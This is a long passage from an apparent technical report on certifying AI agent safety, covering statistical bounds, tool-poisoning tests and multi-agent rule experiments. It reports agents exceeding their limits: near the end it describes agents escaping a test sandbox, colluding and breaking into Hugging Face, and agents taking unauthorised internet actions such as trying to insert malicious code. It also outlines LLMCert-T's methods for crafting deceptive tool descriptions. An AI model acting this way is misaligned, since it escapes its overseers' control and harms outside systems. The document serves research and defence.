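Suppose a single number z, from 0 to 10, measures how far a tool's output departs from the format in a filter's training data, and the filter misses z² percent of attacks. A developer samples four cases with z = 1, 1, 3 and 5. The filter misses 1%, 1%, 9% and 25% of attacks, an average of 9%.

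Now let ρ = 1, which allows an average squared change of 1 in z. For any γ of at least 0.02, the adversary's best move takes z₀ to γz₀/(γ − 0.01), which stays within the range for all four cases, and the bound is

γ + 0.09γ/(γ − 0.01).

The bound is lowest, at 16%, when γ = 0.04. The adversary then multiplies every z by 4/3, so the case at z = 5 moves to 6.67, where the filter misses 44% of attacks. Reweighting the sample could not produce such a case, because the filter misses at most 25% of attacks in any of the four sampled cases. Setting γ = 0.06 would also give a valid bound, but a looser one of 16.8%. If γ were below 0.01, the loss would grow faster than the penalty for moving, and the adversary would push every case to z = 10.

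### Training with a price on changes

The same penalised loss can guide training. The procedure of Sinha and colleagues repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example.
2. Starting from that example, make a series of small changes that raise the loss minus γ times the cost of the changes.
3. Adjust the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered example.

Ordinary adversarial training instead sets a fixed limit on how far each example may move. In the paper's experiments with handwritten digits, all the methods classified at least 99% of unaltered images correctly. The penalised method was the most robust to small changes but did worse than the other methods against large ones. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as it would without altered examples.

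### What Sinha and colleagues certify

Their certificate concerns the unknown true population P₀ from which the n training examples came. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the average loss on any population within distance ρ of P₀ is at most

γρ + (1/n) Σ φ_γ(z_i) + ε_n(t),

where ε_n(t) allows for the sample being unrepresentative. This holds for any bounded loss, but a developer can compute it reliably only if the loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes gradually with z. The price γ must also be high enough for the penalty to outweigh the curvature of the loss. The quantity inside φ_γ then has a single peak, and small steps will find it. In networks built from ReLU units, which have sharp corners, finding the highest peak can be computationally intractable. The search might stop at a lower peak and give a "bound" that is too low. Sinha and colleagues used smoother units, and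 the single-peak condition held for 98% of their digit images.

For many agent failures, the loss isn't smooth. A forbidden payment either goes through or doesn't, so the loss jumps from 0 to 1. A developer could certify a bound on a smooth substitute for this loss, but that bounds the failure rate only if the substitute is always at least as large as the true loss.

The error term can also make the certificate useless. It scales roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the sample size. For a model with a million weights and 10,000 examples, this is 10 before constants, while a failure rate can't exceed 1. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be too large for security-critical uses, and left the error term out of their plots. The term is so large because it covers every possible setting of the weights. If a developer instead fixes the model and γ and then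 evaluates φ_γ on 10,000 fresh cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives an error term of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence for losses between 0 and 1.

### Later work on Wasserstein robustness

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search with an approximation. If δ is the square root of ρ, the highest average loss is roughly the ordinary average loss plus δ times the root-mean-square slope of the loss. In the one-dimensional example, this gives 9% + 6% × δ. At δ = 0.5, the approximation is 12.0% and the exact value is 12.25%, but at δ = 3, the approximation is 27% and the exact value is 36%. The approximation can therefore seriously understate the risk for large shifts. This also happened in the paper's experiments, where the computed lower bound on accuracy was higher than the measured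 accuracy for some image classifiers at the largest noise level.

They also built attacks that divide a total budget unevenly among images. In the one-dimensional example, moving every case by 1 raises the average miss rate to 15%, and dividing the same budget in proportion to z raises it to 16%. The effect was much larger on CIFAR-10. Leading robust classifiers averaged 57.66% accuracy when each image had the same limit, and 45.46% when the attacker could change easy images less and harder ones more. A limit on the average change is therefore a stronger test than the same limit on each case.

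The number of samples required is another obstacle. The paper's bound on the distance between a sample of size N and its population shrinks only as N^(−1/k), where k is how many numbers describe each case. Halving the bound takes 2^k times as many samples, which is 1,024 times as many when k = 10. For a CIFAR-10 image, k is 3,072. Other theoretical results avoid this dependence on k for some smooth losses.

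In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) used the approximation to train existing robust classifiers further. This improved the classifiers' resistance to uneven attacks while preserving their resistance to attacks with a fixed limit per image. The improvement was smaller for classifiers that had already trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images. They also point out that when γ is fixed during training, its value may be far from the best one for the developer's intended budget.

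### Why text and tools lack an obvious distance

All these results require a way to measure the distance between two cases. For images, the difference in pixel values is a reasonable start. For text, changing one letter can reverse the meaning, as when "Do not delete the backups" becomes "Do now delete the backups", while a translation can change every word without changing the meaning. Two tools can have almost identical descriptions even though one reads files and the other erases them. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that nobody has yet developed an adequate measure of distance for the meanings that language models handle.

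One possible substitute is the distance between the texts' embeddings, which Tava used to measure how varied attacks were. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys methods that apply Wasserstein sets to the human preference data used in training language models, including some that work in an embedding space. Such a certificate would cover texts whose embeddings are close together, which might not be the ones an attacker would treat as interchangeable. For agents, distance is more convincing for numerical quantities such as spending limits or the number of documents read.

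### Sampling the population with LLMCert-T

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, avoided the need for a distance. Their method, LLMCert-T, concerns agents that choose from a large pool of tools, some of them published by outsiders. A search program first selects the ten tools whose descriptions best match the user's request, and a language model then picks one. An outsider can interfere by publishing a tool that looks more suitable than it is. Each trial works as follows:

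1. The program draws a user request at random and starts with a pool of 300 ordinary tools.
2. A second language model, the generator, writes five new tool descriptions, taking account of the agent's previous choice. The program makes them more convincing by copying a real tool's parameters, replacing letters with lookalikes and adding labels such as "[official]" or "v2".
3. The agent chooses a tool, and a judge decides whether it suits the request.
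4. The generator replaces its five tools, and the process continues for ten rounds. The trial is a success only if the agent chose a suitable tool every time.

Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each test. The rounds within a trial depend on one another, but the trials are independent, and so they can use the Clopper-Pearson bound. Suppose x of n trials succeed. The 95% upper bound is the success probability p at which x or fewer successes would occur exactly 5% of the time:

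Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to x,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. Any higher p would make the observed result even less likely. The method uses exact probabilities, so it works for small samples and very low or high rates.

The table gives the upper bounds on success for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Yeon and colleagues also tested five defences, and the last column gives the highest bound that any of them reached:

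| What the added tools do | No defence | Best of five defences |
|---|---|---|
| Look official but can't do the job | 20% | 30% |
| Crowd out suitable tools with near-copies | 20% | 45% |
| Ask for more access than the user has | 65% | 82% |
| Contain warnings that lead the agent to refuse | 73% | 88% |
| Do a related but different job | 75% | 80% |

On the two hardest tests, the bound was about 20% for all four models, although they chose suitable tools 71% to 77% of the time when nobody had added any tools. Even when Yeon and colleagues made sure that a suitable tool was always among the ten, the bound on the first test was only 43%, so the agents weren't failing just because the search program left out the right tool.

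### A certificate of weakness

These are upper bounds on the agent's success rate. A bound of 20% means that, with 95% confidence, the agent succeeds in at most 20% of trials and therefore fails in at least 80%. A low bound is evidence that the agent is weak at the task, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe. The 88% in the table is also an upper bound, so the agent's actual success rate may be lower.

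A safety certificate would need a lower bound on success, which the same trials could provide. An upper bound of 20% corresponds to about 179 successes in 1,000 trials, and the matching 95% lower bound is about 16%. A developer could then validly guarantee that at least 16% of trials would succeed, but that would not justify deploying the agent.

The results over ten rounds can also be misleading about a single choice. The bounds on the two hardest tests were already 50% and 55% after one round, and 30% and 33% after five. If the rounds were independent, a 20% success rate over ten rounds would mean about 85% per round, since 0.85¹⁰ is about 0.20. With independent rounds, a 50% success rate per round would leave about one successful trial in a thousand after ten rounds. Most of the failures therefore came early, probably because some requests were much harder than others, as with the repeated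 attacks on Opus 4.5. A developer should measure success over the number of choices the agent will make.

The certificate also depends on which generator writes the tools. On the test with official-looking tools, the bound rose from 20% to 37% or 43% when the generator ignored the agent's previous choices. Each figure is valid for a different population of attackers, and a stronger generator might reduce the bound further. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93% of 200 sampled outcomes. Correcting for its errors could move the two lowest bounds by up to 5 points, compared with an allowance of about 2 points for chance in 1,000 trials.

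### Bounds on a model's possible responses

LLMCert-T counts sampled outcomes, whereas *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) searches through a model's possible responses to each prompt. It builds a tree of responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, always extending the most probable unfinished response. Suppose the completed responses include acceptable ones with a total probability of 70% and violations with a total probability of 12%, leaving 18% unresolved. The probability of an acceptable response must then lie between 70% and 88%, and this range has no sampling error.

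With a threshold of 90%, BEAVER would label this prompt risky because even the upper limit is below 90%. It would label the prompt safe if the lower limit reached 90%, and undecided if only the upper limit did. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts for each of three tasks, with instructions designed to provoke bad responses, and applied the Clopper-Pearson method to the number of risky prompts. In a test of insecure code, at least 27% of the prompts in the population were risky for each model, and at least 46% were risky for Llama 3.3 70B.

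Unlike LLMCert-T's published bounds, BEAVER's verdicts can also support a safety claim. For toxic language, it labelled 142 of 300 prompts safe for Qwen3-4B and 54 risky, and left 104 undecided. The Clopper-Pearson method then gives 95% confidence that at least about 42% of the prompts in that population are safe. But "safe" here allows a toxic response up to one time in ten, which would be far too lenient for an agent that makes payments. BEAVER also needs the model's exact token probabilities, and its test responses had at most 32 tokens. An agent's work can run to thousands of tokens, and the computation needed for the search grows quickly with length.

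Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed a lower limit on the probability of a harmful response to a single prompt. Their program searches the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. Even if the search works badly, the total cannot exceed the true probability. They asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response, so it gave a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of about 5%. The search showed that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. Harmful responses are therefore possible, but the gap between the limits is too wide to tell whether they are common enough to matter. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a method that gives only a lower limit can never show that a prompt is safe.

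| Method | What it limits | Can it show safety? | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Average loss, from above | Yes, for smooth losses | Every population within a set distance |
| LLMCert-T | Success rate, from above | No | Requests and tools drawn by a fixed procedure |
| BEAVER | Chance of an acceptable response, from both sides | Yes, for short responses | Each prompt, and the population it came from |
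| Nazeri and colleagues | Chance of harm, from below | No | One prompt |

### How much a clean test can prove

A developer who wants to show safety needs an upper bound on the failure rate. If a measure doesn't fail in any of n independent runs, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. Nazeri and colleagues' formula uses 0.025 instead of 0.05 because their interval is two-sided, so it would give 0.12%. A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million tasks. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

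Repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent draws from the population. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios, each repeated 100 times, and all runs of a scenario tend to have the same outcome. The test then provides about as much information as 30 independent runs, for which the bound is 9.5%.

The bound also covers only the population that the developer sampled. Suppose 5% of real use lies outside it, perhaps because users have connected new tools. The developer has no evidence about those tasks and must allow for all of them failing, so the bound becomes

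0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%.

More tests on the original population could never bring this bound below 5%. To lower it further, the developer would have to test the missing uses, block them, or justify a less pessimistic assumption about them. A Wasserstein certificate offers such an assumption when the new cases are measurably close to the old ones. If the 5% is an estimate, it needs its own upper bound. Combining two bounds that each hold with 95% confidence guarantees only 90% confidence overall.

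The number of agent types matters separately from the number of runs. Suppose a developer draws 14 types at random, tests each thoroughly and finds that the measure works on all of them. The 95% bound on the share of types for which it fails is

1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 19%.

Running each type a thousand more times wouldn't change this figure. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 types without a failure. A test of 3,000 runs without a failure, divided among 14 types, therefore doesn't establish a failure rate of 0.1% for the population of types. Establishing that rate would require a newly drawn type for each run. If the developer chose the 14 types for convenience, even the 19% bound isn't guaranteed.

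### What ends a certificate

A certificate is no longer valid once the agent's model is replaced, even if nothing else about the agent changes. Bensalem and colleagues propose dividing an agent's protection into three layers, which check its plan, its surroundings and its actions. If each layer works at least 99% of the time, all three work at once at least 97% of the time, however their failures overlap. After replacing the model, the developer can still combine the three probabilities this way but has to estimate them again from new runs.

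A new tool may invalidate only part of a certificate. If an untested tool handles 2% of tasks, a failure-rate bound of 0.1% rises to about 2.1%, because all of those tasks could fail. A developer can avoid most such surprises by recording the exact versions of the model, harness, tools and permissions that the certificate covers. The harness can then block untested combinations, or at least count the tasks that use them.

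Attackers who respond to the measure are harder to detect because they don't change any version number. LLMCert-T partly allows for such attackers by letting its generator respond to the agent's choices, but real attackers may use a different strategy. The developer therefore needs to count actual failures, have people review a random sample of tasks for unreported failures, and regularly commission new attacks.

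If an agent is certified to fail on at most 0.1% of tasks and handles 10,000 independent tasks a week, it should average at most ten failures a week. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of 20 or more failures in a week would be about 0.3%, so 20 failures would be good reason to withdraw the certificate and investigate.

If a developer calculates a separate 95% bound each week for a year, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 93%, assuming independent errors. A simple solution is to divide the 5% error allowance equally among the 52 weeks. With 3,000 new runs and no failures each week, the weekly bound would then be 0.23% instead of 0.1%, but all 52 bounds would hold together with 95% confidence. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a more flexible approach, anytime-valid inference, whose bounds stay valid however often the developer checks the data. Nobody has yet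 worked out how to combine these bounds across several layers of protection.

They would also like a small departure from the tested population to weaken a certificate only slightly. This again requires a way to measure the size of the departure, and we lack one for text.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

With enough use, even very rare failures will happen. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the example of a billion people running agents continuously, in which case a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concerns probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which would take too much computation to estimate by ordinary sampling.

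*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict such failures from a much smaller test. The method measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response contains the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that the model refuses in every test run can have a small elicitation probability, and these small probabilities add up across a large deployment.

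The forecast focuses on the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law, so it shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They estimate this factor by fitting a straight line to transformed values for the ten most dangerous queries in the test, then extend the line.

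Suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million for the top query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the top query in 1,000. The logarithm to base 10 has gone from −6 to −4, so its size has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, the forecasts are:

| Most dangerous query in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
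| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

In this example, the 1,000 tested queries would probably produce no failures, but a deployment with a million queries would include some that fail more than 5% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They used a test of 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, although answers to such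 questions may not match what an agent does.

These forecasts come without a stated confidence level, so they are not certificates. They depend on only ten queries, and the experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. The method also assumes the test and deployment queries come from the same population. It therefore doesn't account for attackers who adapt or users who start giving the model new kinds of work.

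Measuring each elicitation probability can require many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed with importance sampling. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, samples from this unsafe version, and corrects for the change. If a response is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. The correction recovers the original model's failure rate only if the unsafe version can produce all the harmful responses that the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* applies the same idea by changing the model's weights.

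*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that deliberately causing many failures in agents that act may be dangerous if the failures are severe, so a developer should do this only in an isolated environment. Its method instead trains agents so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of the worst cases. During training, it repeatedly splits the tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a larger one that stands in for deployment. Predictable failures can still be frequent or severe, so the developer has to check the risk itself as well as the accuracy of the forecast.

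Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release. The highest elicitation probability so far would show how close the model is to producing an unwanted behaviour, and a developer could use the fitted line to estimate how many more queries the model could handle before the risk became too high. Live data would also reduce the problem of a changing population, because each new forecast would draw on recent queries. The developer could then withdraw or retest an agent before the first serious failure.

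## Setting rules for agents that affect one another

A certificate for a single agent doesn't cover what happens when several agents share money, tools or a deadline, so the developer also needs rules for how the agents interact. Some rules leave the agents no choice, as when multi-CaMeL's interpreter blocks a message that depends on untrusted data. Others only change the agents' incentives, and are safe only if the agents respond as the developer hoped.

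Suppose a team of agents works to a shared deadline, and after each missed deadline the system shuts down the agent with the smallest computing budget. The threat might make every agent work harder. But the agents with larger budgets might also realize that a missed deadline won't get them shut down. Testing one agent at a time can't show which will happen, because the rule has no effect on an agent that works alone.

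In the earlier notation, a measure m had a loss L(m, z) in case z. For a rule r and a group of agents g, the loss is

L(r, b(r, g)),

where b(r, g) is how the group behaves under the rule. A new rule changes the behaviour as well as the consequences, so a developer can't work out its loss from tests of the old one. A new model can also change the behaviour while the rule stays the same.

### Five rules for one game

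Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, measured these effects by changing only the part of the agents' instructions that states the rule. In the game, three agents hold a total of 12 units of resources and must together contribute a set amount, the threshold, to a common fund. In each of up to three rounds, every agent decides how much of its remaining resources to contribute. The game ends as soon as the fund reaches the threshold. If the fund is short after the third round, all remaining agents are eliminated. The standard instructions told each agent to survive and become the richest.

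The five rules differ in what happens after a failed first or second round. One eliminates nobody until the end. The other four each eliminate one agent: a random one, the one with the most votes against it, the poorest, or the richest. An eliminated agent forfeits whatever it has left. Elimination represents real consequences such as throttling an agent or shutting it down.

Chen's standard example has a threshold of 10 and three agents, here called A, B and C, with 1, 5 and 6 units. If nobody contributes in the first round, the five rules lead to very different positions:

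| Rule | Who goes out | Units left | Can the rest still pay 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End only | Nobody | 12 | Yes |
| Random | A, B or C | 11, 7 or 6 | Only if A went out |
| Vote | Whoever gets the most votes | 11, 7 or 6 | Only if A went out |
| Poorest | A | 11 | Yes |
| Richest | C | 6 | No |

Under the "poorest" rule, B and C can let the first round fail, lose A, and pay the 10 units in the second round. They could have paid the same 10 units in the first round and kept A in the game, but waiting protects them from a failed attempt. Suppose B contributes all 5 of its units, C contributes 4 and A contributes nothing. The fund is one unit short, B is now the poorest, and the rule eliminates B even though it gave the most. Unless B and C trust each other to pay in full, each is safer holding back and letting A be eliminated.

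### The safest rule depended on the model

Chen ran all five rules on 228 combinations of resources and thresholds with seven populations, each consisting of a single model, for a total of 33,924 games. The table shows the average share of agents eliminated:

| Model | End only | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
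| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

Changing only the rule changed losses by 22 percentage points for GPT-4.1 nano and by 58 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest and largest effects among the seven models. The "richest" rule was the safest for Gemini 3 Pro but for none of the other six, so a developer who tested Gemini 3 Pro would choose it. If the developer later switched to Claude Haiku 4.5 and kept the rule, losses would rise from 9% to 58%, that model's highest under any rule. The least safe rule was "poorest" for the two Gemini models, "vote" for GPT-5.1 and "richest" for the other four.

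The agents' written reasoning helps explain the differences. The "richest" rule can protect everyone if the richest agent covers the whole shortfall to save itself, and Gemini 3 Pro's agents seem to have done this. GPT-4.1 mini's agents instead often tried to avoid finishing the round as the richest, and the fund then fell just short. Eliminating the richest agent also removed resources the group needed, so the survivors could still cover the shortfall in only 33% of these games, compared with 96% when the rule eliminated the poorest. Under the "vote" rule, GPT-5.1's agents saved their resources to bargain with. In the games that failed, they contributed only 5% of the threshold in the first round.

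The criteria used earlier to compare models also apply to these rules. If each of the seven models is equally likely, "end only" has the lowest average loss, at 9%, and "random" is second at 19%. Their worst results are almost the same, at 41% and 40%. "Random" is better for limiting the shortfall against each model's best rule. It is never more than 21 percentage points behind, while "end only" is 32 points behind for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who knows which model will run has no reason to choose either rule without first testing that model.

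The "poorest" rule was not decisively the safest for any model in any of the 228 combinations, and a poorest agent went out in 30% to 87% of the games played under it. A developer with no test results could therefore reasonably rule it out, although four of the models lost more agents under the "richest" rule.

Chen also compares the models with simulated players that try to cooperate but make a random choice 10% of the time. All seven models did worse than these players under the "poorest" rule and better under the "random" rule. Doing better under "random" doesn't show that the models did well, because the simulated players lost 79% of agents under that rule. The actual losses are a better guide to which rule to use than these comparisons.

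### Naming the agent that bears the loss

To find out why agents let the poorest one go out, Chen removed the words that identified it. The instructions then no longer revealed which agent a failure would eliminate, although the rule itself worked as before. This experiment used GPT-5.1, the model with the highest losses under the "poorest" rule, and 17 combinations of resources and thresholds:

| Version of the "poorest" rule | Games in which a poorest agent went out |
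|---|---|
| Named, one round | 81% |
| Not named, one round | 22% |
| Named, three rounds | 87% |
| Not named, three rounds | 65% |
| Named in neutral wording, three rounds | 84% |
| Named, with a cooperative goal, three rounds | 68% |

In the one-round game, average contributions rose from 29% of the threshold to 129% when the agents didn't know who would bear the loss. Chen concludes that naming the target causes the targeting. But agents that don't know the poorest will go out also can't plan around it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of naming the target from the effect of knowing the rule. The neutral wording still told agents the rule and made almost no difference, which suggests that knowing the rule matters more than the tone.

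Hiding the target worked much less well over three rounds. After the first elimination, agents could see who had been eliminated, and at least one agent worked out the rule in 43 of 44 games. That can explain only part of the result, because most of the eliminations of poorest agents came in the first round, before anyone had seen the rule applied. With two more rounds to come, an agent loses little by holding back. The fund then falls short, and the hidden rule eliminates the poorest agent whether or not anyone intended it.

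Hiding the "richest" rule also raised losses over three rounds by 29 points among GPT-5.1's agents, because the richest had no special reason to pay when they didn't know that the richest would go out. A developer who hides a rule should therefore expect agents to discover it, and should check whether any agent was relying on knowing it.

### What the game leaves out

The game's three agents can't talk, form agreements or pay one another, and elimination is the only kind of loss. Real teams usually have more options. The competitive goal also affects the result, which fell from 87% to 68% with a cooperative goal. Several of the seven models were small or already old when Chen tested them, and newer ones may behave differently.

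None of Chen's games mixed models, which is the most important limit on applying the results to a varied population. An agent's best choice depends on what it expects from the others, so averaging the results for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't predict what a team containing both would do. Seven models can form 84 different teams of three, and Chen tested only the seven in which all three agents use the same model.

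Other simulations also support the finding that rules matter. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) changed only the trading rules in a small artificial market and found that prices, quantities and efficiency changed in four model families. The model also matters when the rules stay fixed. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes Emergence World, a simulated town in which five groups of ten agents started from the same position. All ten agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast died within four days, while all ten running on Gemini 3 Flash survived the full 15 days, though with a good deal of violence. A group of mixed models ended with three survivors. Each group ran only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

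Chen recommends reusing the procedure instead of the numbers. The developer measures how resources are divided in the real system, runs each candidate rule with the models that will operate there, and rejects any rule whose losses exceed a limit set in advance. The developer has to repeat the tests whenever the model, the instructions or the rule changes, and between tests should monitor whether the same kind of agent keeps bearing the losses.

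### Rules for a whole economy of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, extends the idea of governing agents by rules to large markets where agents with different owners hire and pay one another. The proposal has four layers: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

Before a purchasing agent can buy computer parts in such a market, for example, it must pass safety tests and receive a digital identity tied to its legal owner. It registers as a buyer, which limits the tools and data it can use. For a large order, it may have to deposit a bond, which it loses if an independent reviewer finds that it cheated. A tamper-proof record stores its actions, and its past conduct affects which jobs other agents will give it. The market is a sandbox with controlled connections to the outside,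 so a person may have to approve the final payment.

Other rules cover the combined effects agents have on one another. If a hundred purchasing agents start bidding against each other and trading suddenly speeds up, an automatic circuit breaker can raise the cost of each transaction, slow the busiest agents or stop the market. The rules also charge agents for harm they cause others. An agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, for example, would pay a higher fee because the clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone.

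Tomašev and colleagues argue that such a market may be easier to govern than a single very capable model, because overseers can observe and regulate transactions more easily than a model's internal reasoning. They also discuss several weaknesses. A market is useful only if it can affect the outside world, but every connection to it is a possible route for harm. Human reviewers may be unable to keep up with approvals. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless buyers pay extra for certified safety. Anyone who gains control of the central registry or monitoring system can turn the safeguards off or use them against others.

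The layers protect against one another's failures only if those failures are largely unrelated. This may not hold if the traders, the reviewer that judges disputes and the monitor all run on similar models, which can share weaknesses.

### Which parts have evidence

The full proposal is still a plan, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of its measures are not fully developed. Some parts have been tried in simulations, with mixed results.

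Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested records, sanctions and outright prevention in their own version of the simulated town, using only Grok agents. Each action produced a signed entry in a record. In one setup, the system also checked each entry against a rule and refused crimes such as theft before they took effect. It refused 341 attempts over 18 runs, and no crime succeeded. The design guarantees that result, as with coded rules on a single agent. When the system signed every action but nothing used the signatures, crime stayed at its usual level.

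When agents could report crimes from anywhere, the record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. In four of five matched pairs of runs, agents committed fewer crimes with the record. But punishment worked less well. The typical sanctioned agent committed its next crime within one hour of game time. One agent, whose prompt had steered it towards crime, committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. This is a reason for caution about the proposed bonds and penalties, which depend on agents changing their behaviour to avoid losses.

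The same study tested what happens when the organisation running the market cheats. The organisation's central system let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against others. When every organisation checked the shared record for itself, the same attempts led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. However, the agents could not attack the record system, and the researchers who ran the study also designed it.

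*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on reputation and contracts, including when different models interact. Six models played every combination of partners in four games where cooperation helps the group but each agent can gain by refusing to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3, so refusing earns an agent one extra point whatever its partner does.

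A contract can reverse this. Suppose both agents agree that if only one cooperates, the other must pay it 2 points. The agent that refuses then ends up with 1 point and its partner with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. The table shows how far each arrangement moved the groups from no cooperation (0%) to full cooperation (100%), measured by their average points:

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
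|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners included | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that agents can let choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

In theory, full cooperation is a stable outcome under each of these arrangements, although the simpler form of reputation needs a weaker definition of stability. In practice, reputation achieved less than half as much as contracts, and extra information about past partners seemed to make it worse. This is a problem for markets where agents often deal with strangers and rely on reputation to decide whom to trust. These results are averages, and models differed widely. With a mediator, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning obtained 87% of the possible gain, while the older GPT-4o obtained only 24%. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching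 to the models that scored best, mediators, contracts and repeated play all came close to full cooperation. The study's contracts were always enforced, which may not be true in practice.

More cooperation isn't always safer, because sellers who fix prices are cooperating too. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents competed as sellers for the highest profit. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings, so a ban on private messages would not have stopped them. Tomašev and colleagues want markets to search transactions for signs of such collusion, but the Anthropic experiment didn't test a detector.

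Another experiment shows why a circuit breaker might be useful. Anthropic gave agents jobs to run on a system with limited capacity. The agents sent it requests up to 30 times per second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. A charge for each request might have prevented this, but it could also have led the agents to try another tactic, so it would need its own test.

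### What two incidents show about testing agents alone

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 made contact through a shared internal service and about 700 joined the attack. The group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

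A test of one agent would have missed this extra ability. Contact between agents also undermines the failure-rate bounds discussed earlier. Those bounds require independent runs, but when agents are in contact, one agent's discovery can cause hundreds of failures. Test designers therefore have to check that runs cannot affect one another, including through shared services.

The incident was partly caused by how the individual models had been trained. According to OpenAI's report, training with an official collaboration tool had probably taught them that working with other agents helps, and they tried to do so even where no such tool was available. It is less clear how much the contact itself changed their behaviour, because, as Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents most likely to find the others were already looking for ways to cheat.

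The second incident happened the same month at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Most came from one agent's sustained effort, which included trying to insert malicious code into a public project. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

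This was mainly a failure of individual agents, and tests of individual agents revealed it. But one agent also left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Resetting each agent's computer between runs would not have removed the messages or instructions. In both incidents the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, so neither shows how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

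Developers still publish few tests of groups of agents. Anderson found only two examples in the safety reports that accompany new models: some basic tests of group ability for Claude Opus 5, and a simulated competition between businesses run by agents.

### Why work on single models still matters

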